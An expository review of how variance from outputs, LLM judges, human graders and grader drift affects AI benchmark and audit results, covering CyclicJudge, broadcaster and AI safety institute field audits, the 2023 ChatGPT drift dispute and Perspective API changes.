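### Ten outputs and five judges

*CyclicJudge* repeats the grading with different judges. Five language models answered the 80 two-part questions of MT-Bench ten times each and took part in 50 simulated therapy sessions from the MindEval benchmark five times each. Each of the five models then graded every output once, including its own. This produced 4,000 scores per model on MT-Bench (on a scale from 1 to 10) and 1,250 on MindEval (on a scale from 1 to 5).

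The researchers divided the variance of a single score into four components:

| Benchmark | Model graded | Prompt | Output | Judge offset | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.530 | 0.266 | 0.947 | 1.486 |
| MT-Bench | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.882 | 0.238 | 0.503 | 1.130 |
| MT-Bench | GPT-5.2 | 0.634 | 0.076 | 0.339 | 0.564 |
| MT-Bench | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.435 | 0.661 |
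| MT-Bench | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.393 | 0.000 | 0.427 | 0.830 |
| MindEval | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.034 | 0.100 | 0.523 | 0.159 |
| MindEval | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.280 | 0.069 |
| MindEval | GPT-5.2 | 0.021 | 0.047 | 0.132 | 0.207 |
| MindEval | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.150 | 0.103 |
| MindEval | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.155 | 0.061 |

On MT-Bench, judge offsets make up only 18 to 29% of the variance in a single score. But in GPT-5.2's average over 80 prompts, a single judge's offset contributes 0.339 to the variance and everything else contributes 0.016, which is where the figure of over 94% comes from.

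Prompts matter less on MindEval because every session uses the same rubric and only the simulated patient changes. Each session also has ten turns, so random variation in individual replies tends to average out.

### Why an estimate of zero doesn't mean a deterministic model

The table lists an output variance of zero for Gemini and Claude on MT-Bench. The researchers calculated output variance by subtracting the residual mean square from the output mean square and dividing the difference by five, the number of judges. The result was negative for these two models, so the researchers replaced it with zero. They interpret the zeros to mean that output variance is negligible compared with the residual, not that it is absent.

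Even that may be too strong, because the calculation underestimates output variance. The residual it subtracts includes prompt-by-judge disagreement, as when one judge dislikes all ten answers to a question. That dislike lowers all ten scores equally, so it doesn't add to the mean square for outputs and shouldn't be subtracted from it. With five judges, the estimate is too low by about a fifth of the prompt-by-judge variance. If that disagreement made up half of Claude's residual, Claude's estimate would be about 0.08 too low, which is more than the whole output variance reported for GPT-5.2. The researchers could avoid the problem by calculating the residual within each prompt, since they have ten answers to every question. Until they do, their conclusion that stronger models give more consistent outputs is also uncertain.

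A model can also write ten different answers that earn the same score. As a judge, Gemini gave the three strongest models average scores between 9.6 and 9.9 out of 10, which left little room for the scores to show differences in quality.

### Taking turns

*CyclicJudge* is named after its method of assigning judges, in which they take turns. Suppose an auditor has n prompts, K judges and enough money for B gradings per prompt. For the same set of prompts, the variance of the average score under three plans is:

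- every judge grades every output: (K × output variance + residual variance) / nB
- a randomly chosen judge grades each output: (output variance + offset variance + residual variance) / nB
- judges take turns, one per output: (output variance + residual variance) / nB

The proof relies on defining each judge's offset as a difference from the panel's average, so the offsets add up to zero. If every judge grades every output, the offsets cancel, but B gradings per prompt then cover only B/K outputs. Random assignment uses a new output for every grading, but some judges will by chance grade more outputs than others, so their offsets don't fully cancel. If the judges take turns, each grades an equal share, so the offsets cancel, and every grading still uses a new output. Taking turns is therefore never worse than the other two plans for a given number of gradings.

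The judges can keep taking turns from one prompt to the next. With five judges and 80 prompts answered once each, every judge grades 16 answers. The auditor should shuffle the prompts first, because if every fifth question were about mathematics, one judge would grade all the mathematics answers.

Here is what the formulas give for Qwen on MT-Bench, with five gradings per prompt:

| Plan | Outputs per prompt | Variance, same prompts | Standard error, new prompts |
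|---|---|---|---|
| One judge grades everything | 5 | 0.951 | 0.98 |
| All five judges grade every output | 1 | 0.0070 | 0.16 |
| Random judge for each output | 5 | 0.0067 | 0.16 |
| Judges take turns | 5 | 0.0044 | 0.15 |

Having judges take turns reduces the variance by 35% compared with random assignment, with reductions of 27 to 40% across the five models. But this advantage nearly disappears when the auditor wants to predict how Qwen would do on new questions of the same kind, because the choice of prompts adds 0.019 to the variance under every plan. Most of the benefit comes simply from using several judges.

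The standard error of 0.15 also applies only if the panel is fixed. If the five judges are a sample of those auditors might use, the standard error is about 0.51, because another panel could be stricter or more lenient on average. Dividing the work differently among the same five judges cannot correct for this.

The researchers also tested how well each plan reproduces the full panel's ranking. They drew 5,000 random subsets of the MT-Bench data and counted how often the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's.

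| Plan | Different top model, 5 gradings per prompt | Different top model, 50 gradings per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One judge grades everything | 51% | About 50% |
| Random judge for each output | 33% | 6.7% |
| All five judges grade every output | 27% | 2.5% |
| Judges take turns | 20% | 0.2% |

With a single judge, collecting more outputs doesn't help, because the result depends on which judge the auditor chose. Gemini was the panel's winner, but two of the five judges scored another model higher, and a third, Qwen, gave itself and Gemini the same average, 8.02. A judge chosen at random should therefore pick a different winner about half the time, and it did. On MindEval, only one judge in five picked a different winner from the panel, and a single judge did so about 20% of the time.

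The remaining 20% for judges taking turns is less serious than it sounds, because Gemini's and GPT-5.2's averages were close, at 8.75 and 8.72. The test also uses the panel's own ranking as the standard, so a plan that reproduces it perfectly would reproduce the panel's mistakes.

### One panel or changing judges

Microsoft found that outputs varied more than grading, while *CyclicJudge* reports that judges mattered far more than outputs. The results are compatible because the two studies measured different parts of grading. Microsoft ran the same panel three times, so its regrading figure leaves out the panel's consistent tendency to grade high or low. *CyclicJudge* measures the differences between judges but not regrading noise, because no judge graded the same output twice.

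The judges in Microsoft's data also differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5% of the claims, GPT-5.4 passed 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 41.7%. The standard deviation of these rates is 10.9 points, about 25 times GPT-5.5's output standard deviation of 0.44. Changing the whole panel would probably matter less than changing a single judge, because the majority vote limits the influence of the strictest and most lenient judges. But even a tenth of the 10.9 points would be more than twice the variation between responses.

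The *CyclicJudge* data give a similar ratio. For GPT-5.2 on MT-Bench, judge offsets have a standard deviation of 0.58 points, about 19 times the 0.03-point standard deviation that randomness in the outputs causes in the average over 80 prompts. If the full panel grades every output, as in Microsoft's study, the offsets cancel and output variance matters again. For Llama, with one answer per question, output variance then contributes slightly more than the residual to the variance of the average.

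### Other studies that vary the judge

Several other studies fit this explanation. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a test of redrawing scientific figures as editable slides, one version of GPT-5.4 graded each of 10,000 outputs three times. The scores for a single output had a standard deviation of 3.0 to 3.8 points, but no system's average changed by more than 0.4 points.

Changing the judge affected scores more than having the same judge grade again. In *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (2026), two judges each graded 40 projects three times. Their repeated scores had standard deviations of 0.9 and 0.7 points out of 45, but their averages differed by 5.1 points. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), up to one in six verdicts changed when the same judge graded again, but repetition accounted for almost none of the variance in scores, while the choice of grader accounted for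 11 to 24%. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) had a Gemini judge vote three times on how far chatbots flattered their users. The votes agreed closely, but a DeepSeek judge's scores averaged 0.34 points lower on a five-point scale.

*Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) and *scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that analyse biological data. In both studies, agents attempted each task several times, and four different LLM judges scored each attempt against a rubric. On the spatial biology tasks, the average standard deviation was 5.3 points across judges scoring the same attempt and 8.7 points across repeated attempts. On the single-cell tasks, the figures were 5.5 and 6.3. Scores therefore varied at least as much between attempts as between judges, even though the judges were different LLMs.

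One reason may be that the rubrics list specific steps for judges to check, and the judges' scores had average correlations of 0.93 and 0.90. Long analyses also give an agent many chances to go wrong. More importantly, these figures describe single attempts, not a system's average score. Each system made 72 attempts at the spatial biology tasks, and averaging over them reduces a standard deviation of 8.7 to about 1.0 but doesn't reduce a judge's offset. The 5.3 points combine offsets with disagreement about particular attempts. If offsets made up even 4% of that variance, they would affect the average more than the variation between attempts would. An auditor comparing such studies therefore needs to know whether the judges changed and whether the figures apply to one output or to an average.

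### Disagreement that a single offset can't describe

A strict judge can lower some systems' scores more than others, so its effect doesn't always cancel when auditors compare systems. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of reasoning about laboratory procedures, model scores ranged from about 0.3 to 0.66. Replacing GPT-5.6 Terra with Claude Opus 5 as the judge raised the scores of all nine models, by amounts ranging from 0.025 for GLM 5.2 to 0.106 for Claude Opus 5 itself. Claude's lead over the second-placed model grew from 0.074 to 0.107, and two pairs of lower-ranked models swapped places.

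Some of this may be self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs. *PLE* (2026), a test of engineering work, estimates it by changing the judge from Claude Opus 5.5 to Gemini 4 Argon. Claude's score on one group of tasks rose by 1.3 points and Gemini's by 3.6, so the two judges' combined self-preference was about 2.3 points. On MindEval, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored itself 0.41 points above the panel's average and scored every other model below it.

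*CyclicJudge* allows for such differences by estimating each judge's offset separately for each model. But an auditor can't apply those offsets to another test. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval.

The *CyclicJudge* residual still combines prompt-by-judge disagreement, output-by-judge disagreement and regrading noise. *CyclicJudge* states that rotating judges reduces all three only gradually. This understates the benefit when every judge takes a turn on every prompt, because the rest of the panel then balances a judge's particular strictness about one question. With only one output per prompt, the judges cannot balance each other within a prompt.

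Separating the three parts would not require more work. Two answers to each MT-Bench question, each graded twice by all five judges, would require 1,600 gradings per model instead of 4,000. Microsoft's design already includes the necessary repetition, because three judges vote separately in each of the nine runs. Its analysis combines their votes into a majority verdict, so a response that appeals only to this panel looks like a good one. Analysing the votes separately would show how much of the variation between responses depends on who grades them.

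### Spending a budget on outputs or graders

*CyclicJudge* counts the cost of gradings but not of outputs. When outputs also cost money, and the judges share the work equally, the most efficient number of gradings for each output is:

gradings per output = √[(grading variance / output variance) × (cost of an output / cost of a grading)]

Grading variance here means the variance between gradings of one output after removing the offsets. It is the residual when different judges grade the output, and regrading noise when the same judge or panel grades it repeatedly. The calculated number of gradings per output can't be less than one, and if it exceeds the number of judges, all of them should grade every output.

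If outputs are almost free, each needs only one grading, which is the *CyclicJudge* plan. If an output costs as much as a grading, the formula gives 2.4 gradings per output for Qwen on MT-Bench. Grading each output with rotating pairs of judges would then give about 14% less variance than using one judge per output, for the same money. The true advantage may be smaller because the published variance components used in this calculation probably understate output variance.

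Outputs from agents can cost far more. In *PLE*, Claude Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code cost an average of $17.18 per attempt at a task. If a MindEval session cost a hundred times as much as a grading, the formula would give 12.6 gradings per session for Qwen, so all five judges should grade every session.

Having the same panel grade a response again is worthwhile less often. In Microsoft's study, grading each GPT-5.5 response twice would be more efficient than grading it once only if collecting a response cost at least 17 times as much as grading it. For Claude, the threshold is about 5 times. Microsoft's advice to collect more responses is therefore sound for ordinary chatbot answers, but it doesn't extend to expensive agent runs or to decisions about using different judges.

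Auditors who want to know how a system handles new prompts should usually add prompts before repeating old ones. *CyclicJudge* shows that, for a fixed number of outputs, one output per prompt gives the smallest variance until the prompts run out. The cost of writing prompts can change this advice, as in the formula by Zhou and colleagues.

An auditor who has to rule on individual outputs needs to distribute gradings differently. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) aims to minimise the largest error on any single output. That means grading an output more times when the judge is inconsistent about it, even if the extra gradings do little to improve the average.

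All these plans require a record of which judge graded which output. Keough intended to use one judge throughout, but the software could switch to an older Gemini model when the usage quota ran out, and another script named a third model. The software didn't log the judge for each response. Keough checked the scores for signs of a switch and found none, but cannot confirm that the same judge graded all 8,830 responses.

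## Field audits with several groups of auditors

In a laboratory study, every grader can score every output, but when several organisations audit the same systems together, each usually grades its own share, often because only its staff read the language of those outputs. Readers may then be unable to tell a strict auditor from one who happened to receive bad outputs.

Broadcasters and government institutes have run large field audits with several groups of auditors. In a smaller one by Waight and colleagues (2026), nine people graded the same answers.

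| Audit | Prompts | Outputs per prompt from each system | Who graded each output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasters' news study | 30 questions, translated | One per broadcaster and language | Journalists at that broadcaster |
| Institutes' tests for fraud and data leaks | 156 tasks, translated | One per language | Usually one national team, plus two LLM judges |
| Institutes' hacking tests | 119 tasks | Ten | No judgement needed, because each task has a fixed answer |
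| Waight audit | 50 prompts | One | Nine people |

### The broadcasters' study

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, coordinated the news study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), and the BBC led it. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions, such as who the Pope is and how Donald Trump calculated his tariffs, came from real searches. Four broadcasters asked in English and the other 18 translated the questions, for a total of 14 languages. Each broadcaster told the assistants to use its own news coverage where possible.

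The Finnish broadcaster Yle worked in both Finnish and Swedish, so there were 23 sets of answers. Each set contained one answer from each assistant to each question, collected between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Of the 2,760 possible answers, 271 journalists graded 2,709. They graded answers that their own broadcaster had collected, without knowing which assistant had written them. They rated accuracy, sourcing, context and other qualities, and marked an issue as significant if, for example, it could materially mislead a reader.

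Overall, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, but the figure was 26% in one set and 67% in another. The last column of the table estimates the typical gap between the lowest and highest percentages among 23 sets if the sets differed only by chance and each had about 118 independent answers.

| Significant issues | All answers | Lowest set | Highest set | Actual gap | Gap expected from chance |
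|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 45% | 26% | 67% | 41 points | 18 points |
| Sourcing | 31% | 14% | 51% | 37 points | 16 points |
| Accuracy | 20% | 8% | 40% | 32 points | 14 points |
| Context | 14% | 4% | 24% | 20 points | 12 points |

Chance variation in the answers therefore can't explain the widest gaps. Strict grading might, but so might the language, the country, the amount of news the assistants could find there, or the instruction to use a particular broadcaster's coverage. All of these changed together from one set to the next. The EBU and BBC warn that they did not design the study to compare countries or languages, and they expect that journalists' different readings of the scale caused some of the variation. Chance could also explain a gap of less than about 13 points between two broadcasters.

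In one of the study's examples, Radio-Canada and the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked AI assistants whether Trump was starting a trade war. In ChatGPT's answer to Radio-Canada, Trump's main targets were Canada and Mexico, while in Perplexity's answer to VRT, the main target was the European Union. The EBU and BBC suggest that the facts may depend on who is asking. But the example compares single answers from two different assistants, so the difference could come from the assistant, the language, the requested sources or chance.

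The comparison between assistants is much stronger because every broadcaster graded all four, so a strict newsroom raises the count for each of them. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Most of Gemini's excess came from sourcing. All four assistants had significant accuracy issues in between 18 and 22% of their answers.

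The researchers also had one measure that didn't require a journalist, because a program can check whether an answer contains any web link. Answers in English included at least one link more often than answers overall. Differences between graders can't have caused this difference, but it could still reflect country or broadcaster rather than language.

Each broadcaster's project team checked the significant issues its journalists reported, and a central team then checked further. This process would catch a journalist who was too strict more readily than one who overlooked errors, because the local check began with issues the journalists had already found. Each journalist graded only about 11 answers on average, so individual habits partly averaged out within a newsroom, but standards shared by the whole newsroom did not.

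The BBC had graded the same four assistants once before, using answers from December 2024. The share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% of 362 in that round to 37% of 237 in the second. Chance variation in the answers would not normally produce so large a drop, but the auditors had also changed several things between rounds. The first round used paid versions of at least three of the assistants, and the second used free ones. The second also had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which are harder for assistants to answer well. If the second group of journalists had regraded some of the first round's answers, the results would have shown whether the BBC's grading standards had changed too.

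### How the broadcasters could have compared their graders

Newsrooms could have exchanged transcripts for much of the study without translation. Fourteen of the 23 sets share a language with at least one other: four are in English, three each in French and German, and two each in Dutch and Swedish. Having a second newsroom regrade 60 answers from each of these sets would have added 840 gradings, increasing the total by 31%. If the two newsrooms disagreed about a fifth of the answers, the estimated difference in their strictness would have a standard error of about 6 points. That is precise enough to show whether strictness explains a gap of 41 points, but not a gap of 10.

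The work would take a lot of time, since journalists told the researchers that checking a single answer could take several hours. An exchange would still be a better use of that time than asking every question again, because chance already doesn't adequately explain the widest gaps. Repeating a few questions would help with the narrower gaps. To compare the strictness of, say, Lithuanian and Georgian journalists, the study would also need people who could grade answers in both languages, or translations that both newsrooms could grade.

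Having broadcasters regrade each other's samples can't reveal a standard they all share. All the graders worked for organisations whose reporting the assistants were using, and sometimes misquoting. The EBU also campaigns for stricter rules. In July 2026 it called for enforceable accountability from AI companies, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the previous year's 45% figure. The journalists may have been entirely fair, but having people outside public broadcasting regrade a sample would test that better than measuring agreement among the 22 newsrooms.

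### Nine languages and one run

Government AI safety institutes have also audited models together, mainly to improve their methods. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) covers their second joint exercise, which tested how well safeguards work in different languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, which tested AI agents. One part of that exercise tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information, and the other tested hacking.

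In the fraud and leakage tests, Singapore's institute ran two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. It then sent the transcripts to national teams, each of which graded those in one to three languages. Running everything in one place prevented differences in the teams' software from affecting the results. But each agent attempted each task only once per language.

Model A, the larger agent, behaved acceptably on 33 to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and Model B on 14 to 35%. In a single run, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 12 points between the best and worst of the nine languages for Model A, and about 10 for Model B. The actual gaps were about twice as large. The agents may really be less safe in some languages, but the teams also reported translation errors that stopped some of the agents' tools from working, and national annotators did not all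 grade the same way.

Some annotators tried to give every transcript a pass or a fail, while others more readily marked transcripts as impossible to assess. Seah and colleagues define the pass rate as passes divided by all tasks, so an annotator who marks ten transcripts as impossible to assess when a colleague would have passed them lowers the rate by 6 points. The treatment of such cases could also explain why the report gives Model A's pass rate in English as 57.1% in the chapter on Farsi but 60% in the chapter on French. Eighty-nine passes are 57.1% of 156 tasks and 60% of 148, so leaving eight tasks out of the second total would be enough to explain the difference.

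### Comparing national teams through LLM judges

Unlike the broadcasters, the institutes had graders who covered every language. Two LLM judges scored all the transcripts. Judge C, the larger of the two, disagreed with the human annotators on 15 to 36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and Judge D disagreed on 23 to 41%.

The judges are a good reference for comparing the strictness of national teams only if they apply the same standard in every language. In most languages the judges were more lenient than the human annotators, but in Mandarin Chinese both judges were stricter. This might mean that the Mandarin annotators were unusually lenient, but it might equally mean that the judges applied a different standard in Mandarin. The developer of Judge D claims support only for English, and disagreement with the human annotators was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

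Canada's team, which graded Farsi, looked for tasks on which human annotators had graded the English and Farsi outputs alike but a judge had not. These made up 5% of the tasks for Judge C and 15% for Judge D, so Judge C is probably the better reference. The judges' leniency also depended on the subject. By the annotators' standard, Judge D was usually too lenient about fraud in Farsi, but it was too strict about sensitive information more often than too lenient.

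Seah and colleagues conclude that models don't evaluate as well as people. Some of their examples support this, such as a judge that classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In another, a judge classified a result as an outright refusal even though it had noted that the agent began the harmful task. Other disagreements were about what counts as a failure. When an agent started on a malicious request and then paused to ask a question, people failed it for partly complying, but some judges passed it because it had not finished. People also disagreed with one another about borderline cases, including whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Without a figure for how often people disagreed with one another, nobody can tell how much of the 15 to 41% comes from judge error.

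France's team found one avoidable source of error. The judge's instructions began with a step to decide whether the task was malicious, which the auditors already knew. The team wrote instructions without that step and tried them once on a model of its own.

Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's grades for the English transcripts, so four national teams looked at the same outputs. The main findings don't include an agreement rate for these checks. If each team had graded the transcripts without seeing Singapore's verdicts, and the report had listed the four sets of grades separately, a comparison could have shown whether some teams graded more strictly than others.

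The same idea could help compare teams across all the languages. If the annotators for each of the eight other languages also graded the same 50 English transcripts, this would add 400 gradings to the 2,808 in the exercise, or about 14%. These gradings would measure each team's strictness only in English, which may differ from its strictness in its own language, but they would be a better common reference than an LLM judge that reads some of the languages poorly.

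Separating model randomness from other causes requires repeated runs. Korea's team ran Model A five times at each of 11 temperatures between 0 and 1 and found no significant effect of temperature. But only the LLM judges graded these repeated runs, while people graded only single runs. In a later study of how agents handle sensitive data, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) again warned that human and automated grades may conflict because opinions differ about a task and its context.

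### Ten attempts at hacking

The hacking tests avoided the problem of strict graders because the agent had to find a hidden string of text in each task, so an attempt either succeeded or failed. Institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two open models on 40 tasks from Cybench and 79 easier ones from Intercode, with ten attempts at every task.

Over repeated attempts, Model E both passed and failed 39 of the 79 Intercode tasks, and Model F both passed and failed 45. The success rate across all the tasks in a single pass had a standard deviation of up to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model and the wording of its instructions. Two teams that each made one pass could easily differ by 8 points while testing the same model in the same way. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts, but five more reduced it only slightly.

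After running a shared baseline, the institutes varied different settings. Doubling the number of tokens an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million, produced almost no additional successes. Model E's average Intercode score fell by 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. Model F was steadier, possibly because its other settings excluded unlikely tokens. The report's closing list of findings swaps the two models, wrongly describing Model F as the one more sensitive to temperature.

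The researchers estimated the effects of the settings with the Bayesian framework HiBayES. The statistical model they chose has terms for temperature, tools, instructions and token limits, but none for the institute that ran the test. If one institute's computers were set up differently, the researchers could mistake the effect of that difference for an effect of whichever setting the institute was varying. Listing each institute's baseline results separately would make it possible to check for this.

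Such differences in equipment are a real possibility. Both models failed all ten attempts at one task, and in the transcript the researchers examined, the test machine could not reach an online file that opened normally in a browser. In another task, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's, although a more capable agent might have worked around them. An auditor with a working connection might have recorded successes where these institutes recorded failures. Reading the transcripts can expose a fault that blocks every attempt, which running more attempts would not do.

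### Nine people and 50 answers

Waight and colleagues had people judge how chatbots write about state institutions. In the part of the audit that Messing reanalysed, nine people read 50 answers and judged which country each answer favoured, such as the United States or China. Krippendorff's alpha among the nine was only 0.38, but the average of their nine judgments had a reliability of 0.85.

These two figures describe the same data. An alpha of 0.38 means, roughly, that 38% of the variance in one person's verdicts reflects differences between the answers that people in general would recognise. The other 62% is particular to that person or that occasion. When nine people judge the same answer, the shared 38% remains in their average, while the rest shrinks to a ninth, or about 7%. The shared part is then 38 out of 45, or 85%. The general formula for n graders, where r is the reliability of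 one, is:

reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula assumes that people's individual errors are independent. If all nine had picked up the same slant from the same newspapers, that slant would count as part of the shared 38%, and averaging would not remove it.

A reliability of 0.85 means that a second panel of nine similar people would rank the answers in much the same order, though it might reach a different verdict on some of them. If 80% of such people think an answer favours the United States, two panels of nine that vote on it will reach opposite verdicts about 4% of the time. If 60% think so, the panels will disagree 39% of the time.

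Messing compared 45 combinations of LLM judge, wording and temperature with the majority verdict of the nine people. A single combination matched the majority on 66 to 84% of the answers, with an average of 76.3%. Averaging over judges and temperatures raised agreement to 80%. The combinations matched the majority least often on the answers where their own verdicts varied most. Some of these answers are probably close cases that a second human panel might have decided differently, so the remaining 20% aren't all mistakes by the judges.

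All nine people judged the same 50 answers, so random variation in the answers can't explain why one person's totals differ from another's. A table of the individual verdicts would show who leaned towards which country overall and who disagreed about particular answers. Alpha and the reliability of the average don't show this because each combines all the disagreement into one number.

But with only one answer to each prompt, even the individual verdicts can't show whether the chatbots usually answer that way. To find out with the same 450 verdicts, Waight and colleagues could have collected three answers to each prompt and had three of the nine people judge each answer. Everyone would still judge one answer to every prompt, so a person's general leaning would affect all the prompts equally. The reliability of the verdict on any single answer would fall from 0.85 to 0.65, but the auditors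 could compare the verdicts on different answers to the same prompt. They could use the disagreement within each group of three to estimate how much of the difference came from the people judging.

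## Audits repeated over time

Two auditors who work at the same time can exchange transcripts to find out whether their graders differ. When an auditor repeats an audit a year later, the provider may have withdrawn the old model, and the old grader may also be unavailable. The auditor then needs material saved from the first audit to tell whether a change in the score comes from the system, the grader or chance.

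### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) started the best-known dispute about such comparisons. Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the two models then behind ChatGPT. In the first version of the paper, they asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's share of correct answers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* brought this result to the general press.

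In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so "yes" was always the right answer. They tried 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so the apparent collapse in accuracy was largely a switch from one guess to the other. They distinguish a model's capabilities, which come from expensive initial training, from its behaviour, which providers regularly adjust with cheaper fine-tuning. In their view, the data showed a change in behaviour but gave no evidence of lost capability.

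Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites to the test, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. This result is consistent with the reply. They drew the composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about four in five composites in that range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could have recognised many of these and still guessed "prime" for the harder composites that Narayanan and Kapoor chose.

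| Test of GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes only | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Primes and composites, with an instruction to reason step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Primes and composites, without that instruction | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Programming problems solved, reply submitted exactly as written | 52% | 10% |
| Programming problems solved, after removing text that isn't code | 52% | 70% |

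Most of the remaining drop came from a change in how GPT-4 responded to the instruction to reason. The March version wrote an average of 638 characters per answer, while the June version wrote about four. Without the instruction, accuracy fell by only 8.6 points between the two versions. A different prompt might have recovered some of the lost accuracy, but anyone who kept using the old prompt got worse answers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behaviour can harm users as much as a loss of capability.

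They also objected to the scoring of computer code. Chen and colleagues sent GPT-4's complete replies to an automatic judge, and in June the replies usually had formatting marks around the code, which stopped it from running. Once the researchers removed the marks, GPT-4 solved 35 of the 50 problems in June, compared with 26 in March. The judge was the same on both dates, but its results depended on formatting that had little to do with programming skill. The original scoring still measured whether GPT-4 followed instructions, because the prompt had asked for code only. Formatting can also make a newer version look better. On a test that required searching Wikipedia, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the test software couldn't read the March version's replies.

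To check whether chance could explain the changes, Chen and colleagues ran 1,506 opinion questions repeatedly on the March and June versions of GPT-3.5. Two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% of the questions and two runs of the June version on 7.0%, but March and June disagreed on 27%, so randomness explains only a small part of that change. Smaller changes need the same comparison. On a medical exam, 12.2% of GPT-4's answers changed between versions and its accuracy fell by about 4 points. A reader can't tell how many of those changes are due to the new version without knowing how often answers on that exam differ between runs of the same version.

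Auditors can avoid the problem with the prime numbers by asking questions with different right answers. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten recent models on moral dilemmas in paired forms, such as whether they approved of an action and whether they opposed it. With reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended strongly to answer "no" and to choose whichever option came last. If an update removed those tendencies, an auditor who had asked only "Do you approve?" would report a change in the model's moral views. Averaging over the paired forms cancels most of the effect.

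### A grader that changed without notice

In other cases the outputs stay the same and the grader changes. The Perspective API, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, gives a text a toxicity score from 0 to 1. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used it to rescore about 99,000 text fragments that had published scores from 2020. The number scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper gives 49%). About 10,000 fragments went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. Since the texts were identical, the system that produced them can't have caused the difference.

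The drift also distorted comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark, had scored each model's outputs when the model was added, so older entries had scores from older versions of Perspective. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of all 37 models in April 2023, the toxicity rates of 13 models changed, which altered 24 places in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd on the same outputs. Recently added models kept their old scores, so the rescoring itself added little noise.

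Researchers who compare a new method with published results can make the same mistake. For one method of making models less toxic, the average toxicity of the worst of 25 outputs fell from 33.2% to 23.6% when the outputs were rescored only months after publication. Anyone who compared fresh scores for a rival method with the published 33.2% could have credited the rival with an improvement of almost 10 points that came entirely from changes in Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend keeping a control set of texts and rescoring it whenever a model joins a benchmark. If the control scores have changed, the benchmark's maintainers should rescore every model.

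Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers no direct help with moving to another service. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Researchers already cannot go back to the 2020 grader, because Jigsaw retrained the model without offering fixed versions. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts. Researchers can run a replacement on the same texts and measure how its scores differ, but after the shutdown they won't be able to find out how Perspective would have scored a new output.

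### Old and new outputs, old and new graders

An auditor who has kept the old outputs, and can still use the old grader, can separate grader drift from a change in the outputs. Both graders score both sets of outputs. In this example, the scores are the percentages of outputs judged safe:

| | Old grader | New grader | Effect of changing the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old outputs | 80 | 74 | −6 |
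| New outputs | 76 | 71 | −5 |
| **Effect of changing the outputs** | −4 | −3 | |

An auditor who used each grader only on outputs from its own time would see the score fall from 80 to 71. The new grader is stricter than the old one, scoring the old outputs 6 points lower and the new outputs 5 points lower. The new outputs also score lower than the old ones, by 4 points with the old grader and 3 with the new. On average, the change of grader accounts for 5.5 points of the 9-point fall and the change in outputs for 3.5.

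The two graders' estimates of the system's decline differ by one point, which is the interaction, (71 − 76) − (74 − 80) = 1. This difference might be chance, or the new grader might be strict about something the new system does less often, such as refusing without suggesting where to find help. Suppose the auditor sent 500 prompts once on each date and the graders disagree about 10% of the outputs. The grader effect then has a standard error of about 1.4 points and the interaction about 2, so the new grader is clearly stricter, but the interaction could easily be zero. The output effect has a standard error of up to 2.6 points, because the system generated new answers on the second date. The 4-point fall could therefore also be chance, and the auditor would need more outputs per prompt from both dates to tell whether it is.

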